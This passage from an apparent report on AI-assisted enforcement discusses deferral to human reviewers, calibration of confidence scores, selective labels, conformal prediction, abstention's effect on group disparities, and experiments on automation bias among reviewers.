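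With a mixed pool of analysts, the simple method did best in every reported setting. Its cost-weighted errors were 746 to 768, compared with 765 to 790 for the sophisticated methods and 918 for the model alone. One sophisticated method did best when all the analysts had simpler habits, such as following the model's score closely. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to predict how analysts would handle them. Enforcement data usually have the same problem, because base rates are low.

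The weighting of errors in this test also differs from that in enforcement. Missing a fraud counted as about 19 times as bad as refusing an honest customer, whereas in the running example the wrongful penalty is the worse error. The sophisticated methods mostly reduced wrongful refusals but missed more fraud. They could well have won if the test had given wrongful refusals more weight.

The group's 2024 method did better and needs only one recorded human decision per case, whereas many earlier methods need every analyst's opinion on every case. One model estimates the probability of fraud, another estimates each analyst's chance of being right, and an optimiser then assigns the batch of cases within everyone's capacity. Alves and colleagues tested the method with teams of nine simulated analysts in six scenarios. It did significantly better than the alternatives in five, and the result in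 the sixth was inconclusive. It reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. In a typical scenario, errors cost 3.4 units per 100 alerts, compared with 4.0 for random assignment and 4.6 for the classifier alone.

Those gains come from matching alerts to analysts. The test gave the classifier and each analyst roughly a tenth of the alerts, so it could not measure how many alerts need a person. The researchers warn that the system may send the hardest cases to the best analysts, which would make those analysts' performance look worse. They suggest assigning some cases at random to keep staff evaluations fair and collect unbiased data for retraining.

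### A decide-or-defer policy for donated kidneys

In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) built a policy that officials could inspect rule by rule. In the United States, hospitals receive offers of a deceased donor's kidney in order of their patients' priority. If a kidney looks hard to place, the organisation handling it may offer it out of sequence to save time, but this bypasses patients higher on the list. The researchers predicted the chance that somebody would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They treated leaving the sequence needlessly as half as bad as keeping a hard-to-place kidney in it, so the policy recommends leaving when the predicted chance of acceptance is below two-thirds.

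Two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules, each gave an estimate with a 99% confidence interval. A model made a recommendation only if its whole interval lay on one side of two-thirds. The policy acted if at least one model made a recommendation and the other did not contradict it. It made a decision on 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys and deferred on the other 6.5%.

The results by group are less reassuring:

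| Kidneys | Share of test set | Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models committed | 79.4% | The policy | 84.9% |
| Only the tree committed | 7.8% | The policy | 56.5% |
| Only the rule set committed | 6.4% | The policy | 60.6% |
| Neither committed, or they conflicted | 6.5% | A more complex model | 70.4% |

So the policy was less accurate on some of the kidneys it kept than the backup model was on those the policy passed over. This is partly because a confidence interval describes the average for a group of similar kidneys. One group in the tree had an interval of 49.9% to 66.3%, so the tree committed to leaving the sequence, although more than half of those kidneys may have been easy to place. Similarly, an enforcement system could be very sure that 60% of a group of flags are real, but penalising the whole group would still punish four innocent people in every ten. An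 authority using this design should at least require both models to commit, and should also set a minimum probability for acting against anyone.

The audit may be the most useful part for enforcement. An AI agent based on GPT-6 compared the 113 rules behind the policy's decisions with 20 medical publications. It recommended keeping 62 rules, sending cases under 43 others to physicians, and considering the opposite action for the remaining eight. The agent chose the publications and wrote its own criteria, so this is a demonstration, and physicians would need to check the results. But a small team of officials could feasibly read 113 rules, while thousands of individual decisions would usually be too many.

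The kidney study was retrospective, and its "deferred" cases went to another model instead of to people. The fraud studies used simulated analysts. None of these studies deployed a trained deferral rule in an enforcement agency, so the evidence for using one there is still indirect.

### No free lunch

A system that skips the training and follows whichever party is more confident can be less accurate than either party alone, even if both give perfectly calibrated probabilities. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They show that if a fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a yes or no is guaranteed never to be less accurate than the worse of the two parties, it must in effect always follow the same party.

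An invented set of 150 flags shows how this happens:

| Flags | Model's probability of a violation | Officer's probability | Actual violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 |

The system and the human are both calibrated. Each gives 100 flags a 0.9 probability of being real, and 90 of them are. Each gives another 50 flags a probability of 0.2, and 10 of them are real. Each makes 20 mistakes when working alone. A rule that follows the more confident party makes 30, because the party that gives 0.9 counts as more confident (0.9 is further from 0.5 than 0.2 is) and is wrong whenever the two disagree. Calibration describes how often a party is right overall, but it is a poor guide to how often that party is right when the other disagrees.

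Learning to defer can avoid the theorem's limit because it trains on records of how the model and the human performed on the same cases. Suppose the ten flags that only the model rates highly all look like hedges, and the ten that only the officer rates highly all look like wet soil. A trained rule can send the hedges to the officer and leave the wet soil to the model, which cuts the total to 10 mistakes. Peng and colleagues argue that a guarantee requires either some such knowledge of the parties' joint behaviour or independence between their errors. An officer and a model looking at the same photograph are unlikely to make independent errors.

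Certainty is also an exception, because following a calibrated party is always safe when it gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. This supports having one party normally decide and the other override only obvious errors. A field check comes close to meeting the condition, since an inspector standing beside a hedge knows that it isn't manure, but a desk reviewer who is 95% sure does not meet it.

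The theorem treats all errors as equally serious and rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible situation. A particular combination of people and software may still work well in practice, but an authority needs evidence about that combination, which separate accuracy figures for the model and the staff do not provide.

### Whether an authority would have the right records

That evidence is hard to get. Wisconsin's staff saw few images that the software had not flagged, so their decisions reveal little about how they would have judged other fields. Researchers also lack such data. In 2023, Alves and colleagues knew of only two public datasets of real human decisions suitable for training a system with several reviewers, one covering 4,374 chest X-rays and the other 1,471 tweets.

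The method also assumes that the human's accuracy stays the same once the system is running. Madras and colleagues treat the human as a fixed black box. Reviewers may judge a case differently when they know the software has flagged or deferred it, so records from officers who worked without the software may be misleading. An officer who is sent 400 cases in a morning will also probably be less reliable than when the records were made, but the standard loss treats each case in isolation.

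Conditions also change over time as experienced staff leave, snow cover varies, and penalties alter what people do. Researchers have started to study changing pools of reviewers, as in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026). For now, an authority should expect to collect fresh records whenever its staff or its flags change substantially.

The most serious problem is that training requires the true answer, which authorities often know only for cases that the old system led them to investigate. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this "selective labels" problem. Recording the officer's verdict as the truth makes m equal y in every record, so the officer appears infallible. The ideal rule then defers whenever the model's chance of error exceeds c, which is Chow's rule again, and the records contain no information about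 where officers go wrong.

An authority without good records can still apply the idea by hand. It could sort flags into a few types, have officers judge a random sample of each under normal working conditions, and then send inspectors to check which flags were real violations. If an officer judges about 90% of 200 flags of one type correctly, the officer's true accuracy on that type is probably within four percentage points of 90%. This is precise enough to identify types where review clearly helps or clearly doesn't, and the authority avoids training a complicated rule on a handful of real violations.

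## Calibration: what a confidence score must satisfy before it can route cases

The cost rule sends a case to a person when p, the probability of a violation, lies between two thresholds. The software supplies a confidence score s instead. An authority can use s in place of p only if the score is calibrated, which here means:

P(violation, given score s) = s, for every value of s

No real system meets this exactly. To see how close one comes, analysts sort cases into bands and compare the average score in each band with the share of real violations. This invented example covers 10,000 sites whose true status the authority knows:

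| Score band | Sites | Average score | Real violations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 9,000 | 0.02 | 2% | 0 points |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 500 | 0.30 | 28% | 2 points |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 45% | 5 points |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 150 | 0.70 | 60% | 10 points |
| 0.8 to 1 | 150 | 0.95 | 60% | 35 points |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each band. Here it is only 0.9 percentage points, but nine-tenths of the weight comes from the lowest band, where the authority would not act anyway. If all 150 sites in the top band score 0.95, an authority without reviewers that penalises every site scoring above 0.909 would expect to issue about eight wrongful penalties but would actually issue 60.

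An authority should therefore look at the gap near its own thresholds. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also describes the *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any band, which is 35 points in the table. But even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that a score is useful. A system that gave all 10,000 sites a score of 0.059, their overall violation rate, would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the authority choose between them.

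### Repairing the scores

Guo and colleagues found that neural networks had become more accurate than those of a decade earlier but also overconfident. They attribute the overconfidence to training, in which a network that already classifies nearly all its training cases correctly can still lower its loss by raising its confidence.

Their preferred remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides the log-odds behind each score by a single number T, which the designer fits to a set of checked cases not used in training. If T is 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones, so a score of 0.95 (odds of 19 to 1) becomes 0.81 (about 4.4 to 1). Temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for one network that sorted photographs into 100 categories.

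Temperature scaling can never move a yes-or-no score from one side of 0.5 to the other. Wisconsin's boxes scored above 0.8 were wrong more often than right, so no temperature could have corrected those scores. An older method, Platt scaling, can make that correction because it also adds a constant to the log-odds.

*Isotonic regression* divides the scores into ranges and replaces each score with the share of real violations among the checked cases in its range. It merges neighbouring ranges whenever the higher one has the lower share, so that a higher score never gets a lower value. In the table it would turn both 0.70 and 0.95 into about 0.60. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (Kashyap and Wasu, 2026) applied it to a model that judges whether buildings changed between two satellite images. ECE fell from 11.2% to 6.8%, and the ranking of the images hardly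 changed. Isotonic regression has many more values to estimate than temperature scaling, so it generally needs more checked cases.

How good the repair has to be depends on the decisions made using the scores. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call a model *decision calibrated* for a set of loss functions if the average loss that a user calculates from the predictions equals the true average loss. The scores in the table fail this test. With the running example's losses (10 for a wrongful penalty, 1 for a missed violation), penalising the top 150 sites has a predicted total loss of 75 and a true total loss of 600. Dismissing them all would have led to a loss of 90.

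Developers usually measure ECE on the model's confidence in its most likely answer, whichever answer that is. Zhao and colleagues also prove that calibration of this kind is enough for users to whom every wrong answer is equally bad and "I don't know" carries a fixed loss, as in the simplest version of Chow's rule. It isn't enough when a wrongful penalty is ten times as bad as a missed violation, because underconfidence in "no violation" can cancel out overconfidence in "violation" and hide it from a buyer who looks only at ECE.

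With two outcomes, calibrating p solves the problem for any loss function. The data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Decision calibration needs far less data when the user has only a few actions to choose from, although *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that the computation is still inefficient. An authority choosing between penalty, dismissal and review, with only a few outcomes to predict, is unlikely to run into this difficulty.

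### Calibrating to the violation instead of the object

Designers tend to calibrate against the labels they have, which usually record whether an object is in the image. Kashyap and Wasu stress that their model detects physical change, which does not prove a planning violation. An official would need the permits and zoning maps that applied on the date of the image to establish a violation. Kashyap and Wasu know of no public dataset that links building changes in Indian cities to permit outcomes, so nobody could yet calibrate such a model against illegality there.

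In Wisconsin, one in six confirmed fields involved a violation, so recalibrating against legal findings would lower even the highest scores to about 17%, below the running example's review band. The scores would then be accurate but of little use, and the model would need other inputs, such as herd size and the date of spreading, to separate unlawful from lawful cases.

The label should be the final legal finding, after any appeal. An unchallenged penalty is a poor substitute because many wrongful penalties are never challenged.

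### Calibration within groups, and what it cannot equalise

A score can match the average violation rate across all farms but be wrong for each group of farms. Suppose half the farms that score 0.6 are in the north, where 80% of them are in violation, and half are in the south, where 40% are. If reviewers wrongly confirm 20% of innocent cases, the authority in the running example sends a case to review only when p is at least 0.733. It should review the northern farms and dismiss the southern ones, but it dismisses them all because they all score 0.6.

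*Multicalibration* requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a long list, including groups that overlap, such as small farms, northern farms and small northern farms. A designer can approach it by repeatedly finding a group and score band with a large calibration gap and shifting those scores, until no gap exceeds a set tolerance. Each group needs enough checked cases to measure the gap, and twenty would be too few.

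Even perfect calibration in every group leaves error rates unequal. In this invented example, the score takes two values and is exactly right in both districts:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Sites scoring 0.8 | 100 | 500 |
| Sites scoring 0.1 | 900 | 500 |
| Share of all sites in violation | 17% | 45% |
| Innocent sites scoring 0.8 | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 100 of 550 (18%) |
| Violating sites scoring 0.1 | 90 of 170 (53%) | 50 of 450 (11%) |

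An innocent site in District B is more than seven times as likely to get the high score. No adjustment can remove such differences altogether, because the quantities obey an identity. If b is the base rate, v the precision and d the share of violations that the system flags, then:

Share of innocent sites flagged = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × d

If two districts have the same v and d but different base rates, innocent people in them must face different risks of being flagged, unless the system never flags an innocent person or flags nobody at all. Researchers call this kind of finding an impossibility result.

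An authority therefore has to choose between using the same threshold in both districts and using a higher one in District B. The higher threshold could equalise the risk to innocent people, but the authority would then be acting on weaker evidence in District A. Calibration seems the better basis for routing because the thresholds assume calibrated scores. The authority should still publish how often it flags innocent people in each group, since they are the ones harmed by that choice.

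### New places, seasons and sensors

A model that is calibrated on one population of cases may not be calibrated on another. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested a crop-mapping model that its developers had trained for the task on about 5,000 American samples. They applied it unchanged to 37 areas in 12 countries and compared the results with existing crop maps. Accuracy averaged 65% in the United States and 40% in Europe.

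At eight sites they also compared images from the growing season with images from outside it. The place and year stayed the same, so only the timing differed:

| Site and timing | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska, growing season | 84% | 85% | 0.4% |
| Kearney, off-season | 36% | 76% | 40% |
| Urbana, Illinois, growing season | 76% | 78% | 2.7% |
| Urbana, off-season | 10% | 57% | 46% |

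A warning based on low confidence would have missed most of the damage at Kearney. The researchers also measured uncertainty by running the model 20 times on the same images, switching off random parts of the network, and combining the predictions. This uncertainty rose off-season at all eight sites. But the off-season value at Kearney (0.76) was still well below the growing-season value at a site in Texas (1.26), so no single cutoff would work everywhere.

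Degraded images also make confidence scores unreliable. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added artificial cloud, sensor noise and blur to satellite and aerial images and tested classifiers built on 16 image models. Under medium cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and almost every model became overconfident. Even after temperature scaling fitted on clear images, the models pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery had an expected calibration error of about 40%. Abstaining on the least confident 10% of images helped when the images were clear, but the benefit shrank towards zero as image quality worsened.

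Artificial cloud only approximates real cloud, and the researchers did not retrain the underlying models. But the failure of temperature scaling was to be expected, since a correction fitted to clear images contains no information about cloudy ones. An enforcement system should therefore check the date, sensor and cloud cover separately and abstain when they fall outside the conditions of its last calibration test. The buyer will probably have to run that test, because Lehmann and colleagues found no calibration measure reported in 152 papers on models of this type.

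### When the only labels come from flagged cases

All these checks need true outcomes, so they face the same selective-labels problem as learning to defer. Medicine has a similar problem, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces back to work from 1983 on "verification bias": doctors give the definitive test only to some patients, so studies of the tested patients misjudge a diagnostic method's accuracy. In enforcement, the problem can build up over time:

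1. The authority scores 10,000 sites and inspects the 500 that score above 0.5. It finds 300 violations.
2. Nobody visits the other 9,500 sites. Suppose 190 of them, or 2%, are in violation.
3. Staff record all 9,500 as compliant because they have no violation on file.
4. The designer retrains the model on these records. The model learns that sites like the 190 are safe and gives them even lower scores.
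5. The next year, inspectors visit fewer sites of that kind, and the new records seem to confirm the new scores.

Leaving the unvisited sites out of the records avoids the false labels in step 3 but leaves the authority with no evidence about low-scoring sites. Either way, it knows that 60% of its inspections found a violation, but not how many violations it missed.

A random audit supplies the missing evidence. Suppose inspectors also visit 200 of the 9,500 sites, chosen at random, and find four violations. Each audited site represents 47.5 sites, so the estimate is that ordinary inspections missed 190 violations and caught about 61% of the total. Because the audit found only four violations, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 480. The deferral policy should set how many audits to fund. The authority can give sites just below the threshold a higher chance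 of selection, provided it records that chance and weights the results accordingly.

Statistical corrections without random audits rely on stronger assumptions. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the usual methods assume that every case has some chance of receiving a label, which is rarely reasonable when people leave out all the cases that look easy. They also assume that the records contain everything that influenced which cases were labelled. Random audits meet both conditions by design. Without them, an inspector might visit a farm because of an unrecorded phone call from a neighbour, and that farm would not be comparable to unvisited farms with the same score. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decision-makers may have used unrecorded information, the data may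 support only a range of answers.

Some authorities cannot use a random sample. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of pretrial release, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether that person would miss the hearing. Releasing people by lottery would be hard to defend. Inspecting a random field is a much smaller imposition, though it still takes up the time of people, most of whom are innocent.

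The random sample is best for measuring performance, but the authority should not discard its other records. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service uses machine learning to pick tax returns for audit. In a simulation of that task, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) found that models trained only on random audits recovered $1.3 million to $6.2 million less than models that also learned from ordinary audits.

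*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested how selective labels affect several training methods, including learning to defer. The simulated setting resembled child-maltreatment hotlines, where the outcome is known only if a call screener opens a case. Every method that learned from outcomes performed worse, and the decline was especially sharp for the approach of Madras and colleagues.

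### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns scores into sets of possible labels, with a guarantee about how often the sets contain the true label. For a 90% target, a designer might take 99 checked cases not used in training. For each case, the designer computes 1 minus the model's score for the true label, so a large number means the model was badly wrong. The cutoff q is the 90th smallest of the 99 numbers. For a new case, the set includes every label for which 1 minus the score is no more than q.

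Suppose q is 0.65, so a label needs a score of at least 0.35 to enter the set:

| Score for "violation" | Score for "no violation" | Set | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Violation | Candidate for action |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | Violation, no violation | Defer to a person |
| 0.08 | 0.92 | No violation | Dismiss |

If q is below 0.5, the set can also be empty, because neither label scores highly enough. Those cases should go to a person too.

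The guarantee, called *coverage*, is that the set will contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average. It holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, as long as the new cases come from the same population as the checked ones. This makes the method attractive, but the promise is weaker than it sounds. Imagine 1,000 sites, of which 50 are in violation:

| Set | Sites | Sets containing the truth |
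|---|---|---|
| No violation | 850 | 835 |
| Both labels | 40 | 40 |
| Violation | 110 | 25 |

Coverage is exactly 90%, yet 85 of the 110 sites given only the label "violation" are innocent. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a chatbot's chance of releasing a wrong answer, counted over all questions, from the error rate among the answers it releases. A designer can cap the share of innocent sites that get only the "violation" label by computing a separate cutoff from innocent cases. But when violations are rare, even a 1% cap can leave many of those labels wrong.

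Coverage can also hide regional differences. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) adapted the method to satellite images from five world regions and found that the sets were larger where classification was harder. Larger sets are the right response to uncertainty, but in enforcement they would mean more deferrals in those regions. The method also does not account for the consequences of each decision. When a set contains both labels, the model cannot rule out either one at the chosen error rate, but dismissing the case may still be better than reviewing it.

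### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

Abstaining on uncertain cases usually raises accuracy on the rest. In Kashyap and Wasu's test, accuracy rose from 83% on all image pairs to 94% on the most confident half. But Kashyap and Wasu did not report how many pairs in that half showed real changes, and a model can score well by assigning high confidence mostly to images of empty land.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that average accuracy rose on all five of its datasets as the model abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less or lost accuracy. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. In a test of identifying hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy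 fell.

This happens because models learn shortcuts that lead them to make confident errors on certain groups. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so an X-ray model may rely on the tube and miss untreated patients. A confidence threshold removes only low-confidence errors, so these remain. When the researchers trained models to perform about equally well on every group, abstention improved accuracy for every group, but that training needs group labels. The researchers chose datasets already known to contain misleading shortcuts, so their results show that the harm can occur but not how common it is.

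Later work is mixed. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that abstention reliably reduced errors, but its effect on two standard measures of fairness was unpredictable, much like that of abstaining at random. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models are often least certain about under-represented groups, so they abstain more often on those groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes judging a small subgroup by the larger groups it belongs to, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction.

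The harm depends on what happens to the cases the system does not decide. If the authority drops them, violations in the group the system is uncertain about go unpunished, and the victims may belong to the same group. If it defers them to human reviewers, innocent members of that group face more questions and longer waits. An authority should therefore record, for each group, both the deferral rate and the accuracy of the system's decisions on the cases it keeps.

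### Whether language models know when to abstain

Authorities also hold complaints, letters and case files, which a language model could sort. These documents often lack a fact that the decision depends on, such as the date a farmer spread manure. In those cases, the model should return "cannot tell".

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight isn't given. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, and sometimes gave a firm answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain.

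Those models are now old, and newer results are somewhat better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 questions. More reasoning effort and larger size generally improved calibration, and two models did better than the human tester. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so an authority cannot pick a model by accuracy alone.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports the test closest to legal triage. Each question gives a passage from a US court opinion and asks which of several holdings the court was citing. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six ordinary language models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. The most cautious of four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text,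 did so in 30%. It also abstained on 26% of the questions that did list the right holding.

When Demir accepted the best language model's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, but unnecessary referrals to a person rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrongful penalty is 50 times as bad as a review, as this report assumes, that would be a good exchange.

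Most models in this test were cheap and ran on low reasoning settings, and stronger models may abstain more reliably. An authority can check this by repeating the experiment on its own closed cases. It could delete the date of spreading from 200 files, mix them with 200 complete ones, and count how often the model still reports a violation.

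## Experiments on how people review AI outputs

Sending a doubtful case to a person helps only if the person examines it properly. As the cost calculations showed, review loses its value when reviewers confirm too many false flags. Experiments can measure how often this happens, because researchers know the correct answers and control what each reviewer sees.

This research began in aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study in which Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so even though other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error.

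Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues named the tendency automation bias and divided it into two kinds of error. A commission error means following a wrong output, as when an officer confirms that a hedge is manure. An omission error means failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when an officer ignores a neighbour's complaint about a field that the satellite never flagged. The EU's AI Act now mentions automation bias by name. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal effects of including it.

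### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish *weak* automation bias, in which a reviewer never looks at the contrary evidence, from *strong* automation bias, in which a reviewer looks at it and follows the system anyway. Suppose the software has flagged manure where last summer's photograph shows a hedge. A reviewer with weak automation bias confirms the flag without opening the photograph, while one with strong automation bias opens it, sees the hedge, and still confirms the flag because the software's score is 0.9.

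Their example of the weak form is a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

The strong form of automation bias is harder to prove. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the pathologists replaced their own assessment with the AI's, which made 38 estimates worse and 29 better. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias, but a sensible person who trusts a fairly good system will sometimes accept its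 mistakes. Chance could also easily produce a split of 38 to 29.

In a trust game reported by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024, players decided whether to cooperate with a partner after studying the partner's past choices. Among those who had judged the partner very likely to betray them, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as an expert's.

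The two forms need different remedies. An authority can reduce the weak form by showing the summer photograph on the same screen as the flag and giving reviewers time to study it. This would do little for a reviewer who has seen the hedge but trusts the score more. That reviewer needs to learn how often high scores are wrong, or to judge the case without seeing the score.

### Experiments with officials and other professionals

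The aviation results do not fully apply to government offices. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants acted as school board members and chose which of three teachers would lose her job. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her performance. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that human consultants had. They told both groups that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to rely on the scores or the evaluations.

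Most participants overrode the score. Among 605 citizens in the first study, 11.5% followed it when it came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. Among 904 citizens in the second study, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 1,345 civil servants in the third study followed the score less often when it came from an algorithm (4.8%) than when it came from consultants (8.6%).

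The second and third studies also tested *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname instead of a Dutch one. The table gives the share of participants of Dutch descent who dismissed her:

| Study and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
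| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources, citizens dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher 12.3% of the time and the Dutch teacher 8.6% of the time. This gap is the evidence for selective adherence, but it is weak. The gap is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in the one-sided test that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had preregistered, and nearly all of it comes from the participants who saw consultants' scores. The sample was too small to show whether the gap really differed between the algorithm and the consultants.

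The civil servants showed the opposite tendency. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority's algorithm singled out families partly by nationality. When asked for an example of a public algorithm, a third of them mentioned this case. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made them more careful, though the civil servants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey run by a government-owned research programme.

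These studies mainly test whether people trust an algorithm more than an equally confident human. They are a weak test of whether an official will check a flag, because the contrary evidence was in the same small table as the score and each participant made only one decision.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. One group had no AI. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers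 told participants which kind of AI they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no detectable difference, and participants followed both systems equally, though neither very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. The generic AI still changed which gender participants favoured, from women without AI to men with it. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the bias by nationality.

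Reviewers who often ignore a system can still pass on its bias, because small shifts in the same direction add up over thousands of decisions. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are correcting discrimination. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

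### Reviewing a verdict on two faces

Comparing two photographs of faces resembles a desk review because the reviewer has only images and an algorithm's answer. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 American adults whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an initial answer, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and then gave a final one. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

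Seeing the AI system's verdict raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but the system would have been more accurate without human review. Participants overturned many correct verdicts and accepted wrong ones. When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy fell by between 31% and 45% of its starting level after they saw the verdict.

Participants switched to the system's answer more often when they were less confident in their own, and about as often when the system was wrong as when it was right. Those who had only guessed switched on 30% of the pairs the system got right and 33% of those it got wrong. Those who had felt sure switched on 6.7% of pairs in both cases. People switched more often under time pressure. Hua and colleagues did not find that time pressure made people accept more of the system's errors, but the system made only two errors at each time limit, so the test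 could easily have missed an effect.

Other face-matching studies find that a displayed verdict influences people. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) showed this with 376 volunteers, and the effect was the same whether they thought the verdict came from a computer or a person. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found a stronger effect when masks made the faces harder to compare. If an enforcement system defers its hardest cases, reviewers will probably rely on its output most in those cases.

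### Reviewers miss what they rarely see

In most face-matching experiments, half the pairs show different people, but very few travellers at a real border carry somebody else's passport. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an earlier experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about 25% of mismatches when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when a tenth were. Researchers call this the *low-prevalence effect*, and it occurs in professionals too.

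In enforcement, the precision of the flags determines whether real violations or false flags are rare. Reviewers will tend to dismiss real violations if only 12% of flags are real, as in Wisconsin, and to confirm false flags if 90% are real. If the face-matching figures held for a queue where 90% are real, reviewers would wrongly confirm 50% of innocent cases, compared with 25% in a queue split evenly between real and false flags, and the lower limit of the review band would rise from 0.77 to 0.87. A more precise detector may therefore make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in an enforcement queue. An authority could easily overlook it, because high precision and high agreement between reviewers and the detector would both look like good signs.

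Mueller and colleagues tested whether the form of the output matters when mismatches are rare. Londoners judged 160 pairs of faces, 16 of them mismatched, before and after seeing the output of a real face recognition system that got every pair right. One group of 54 saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The output improved both groups' ability to tell matches from mismatches equally, but the group that saw only verdicts was more inclined to answer "match". That group was also overconfident about pairs that were difficult for the system, whereas people who saw scores changed their confidence less when the score was near the match threshold.

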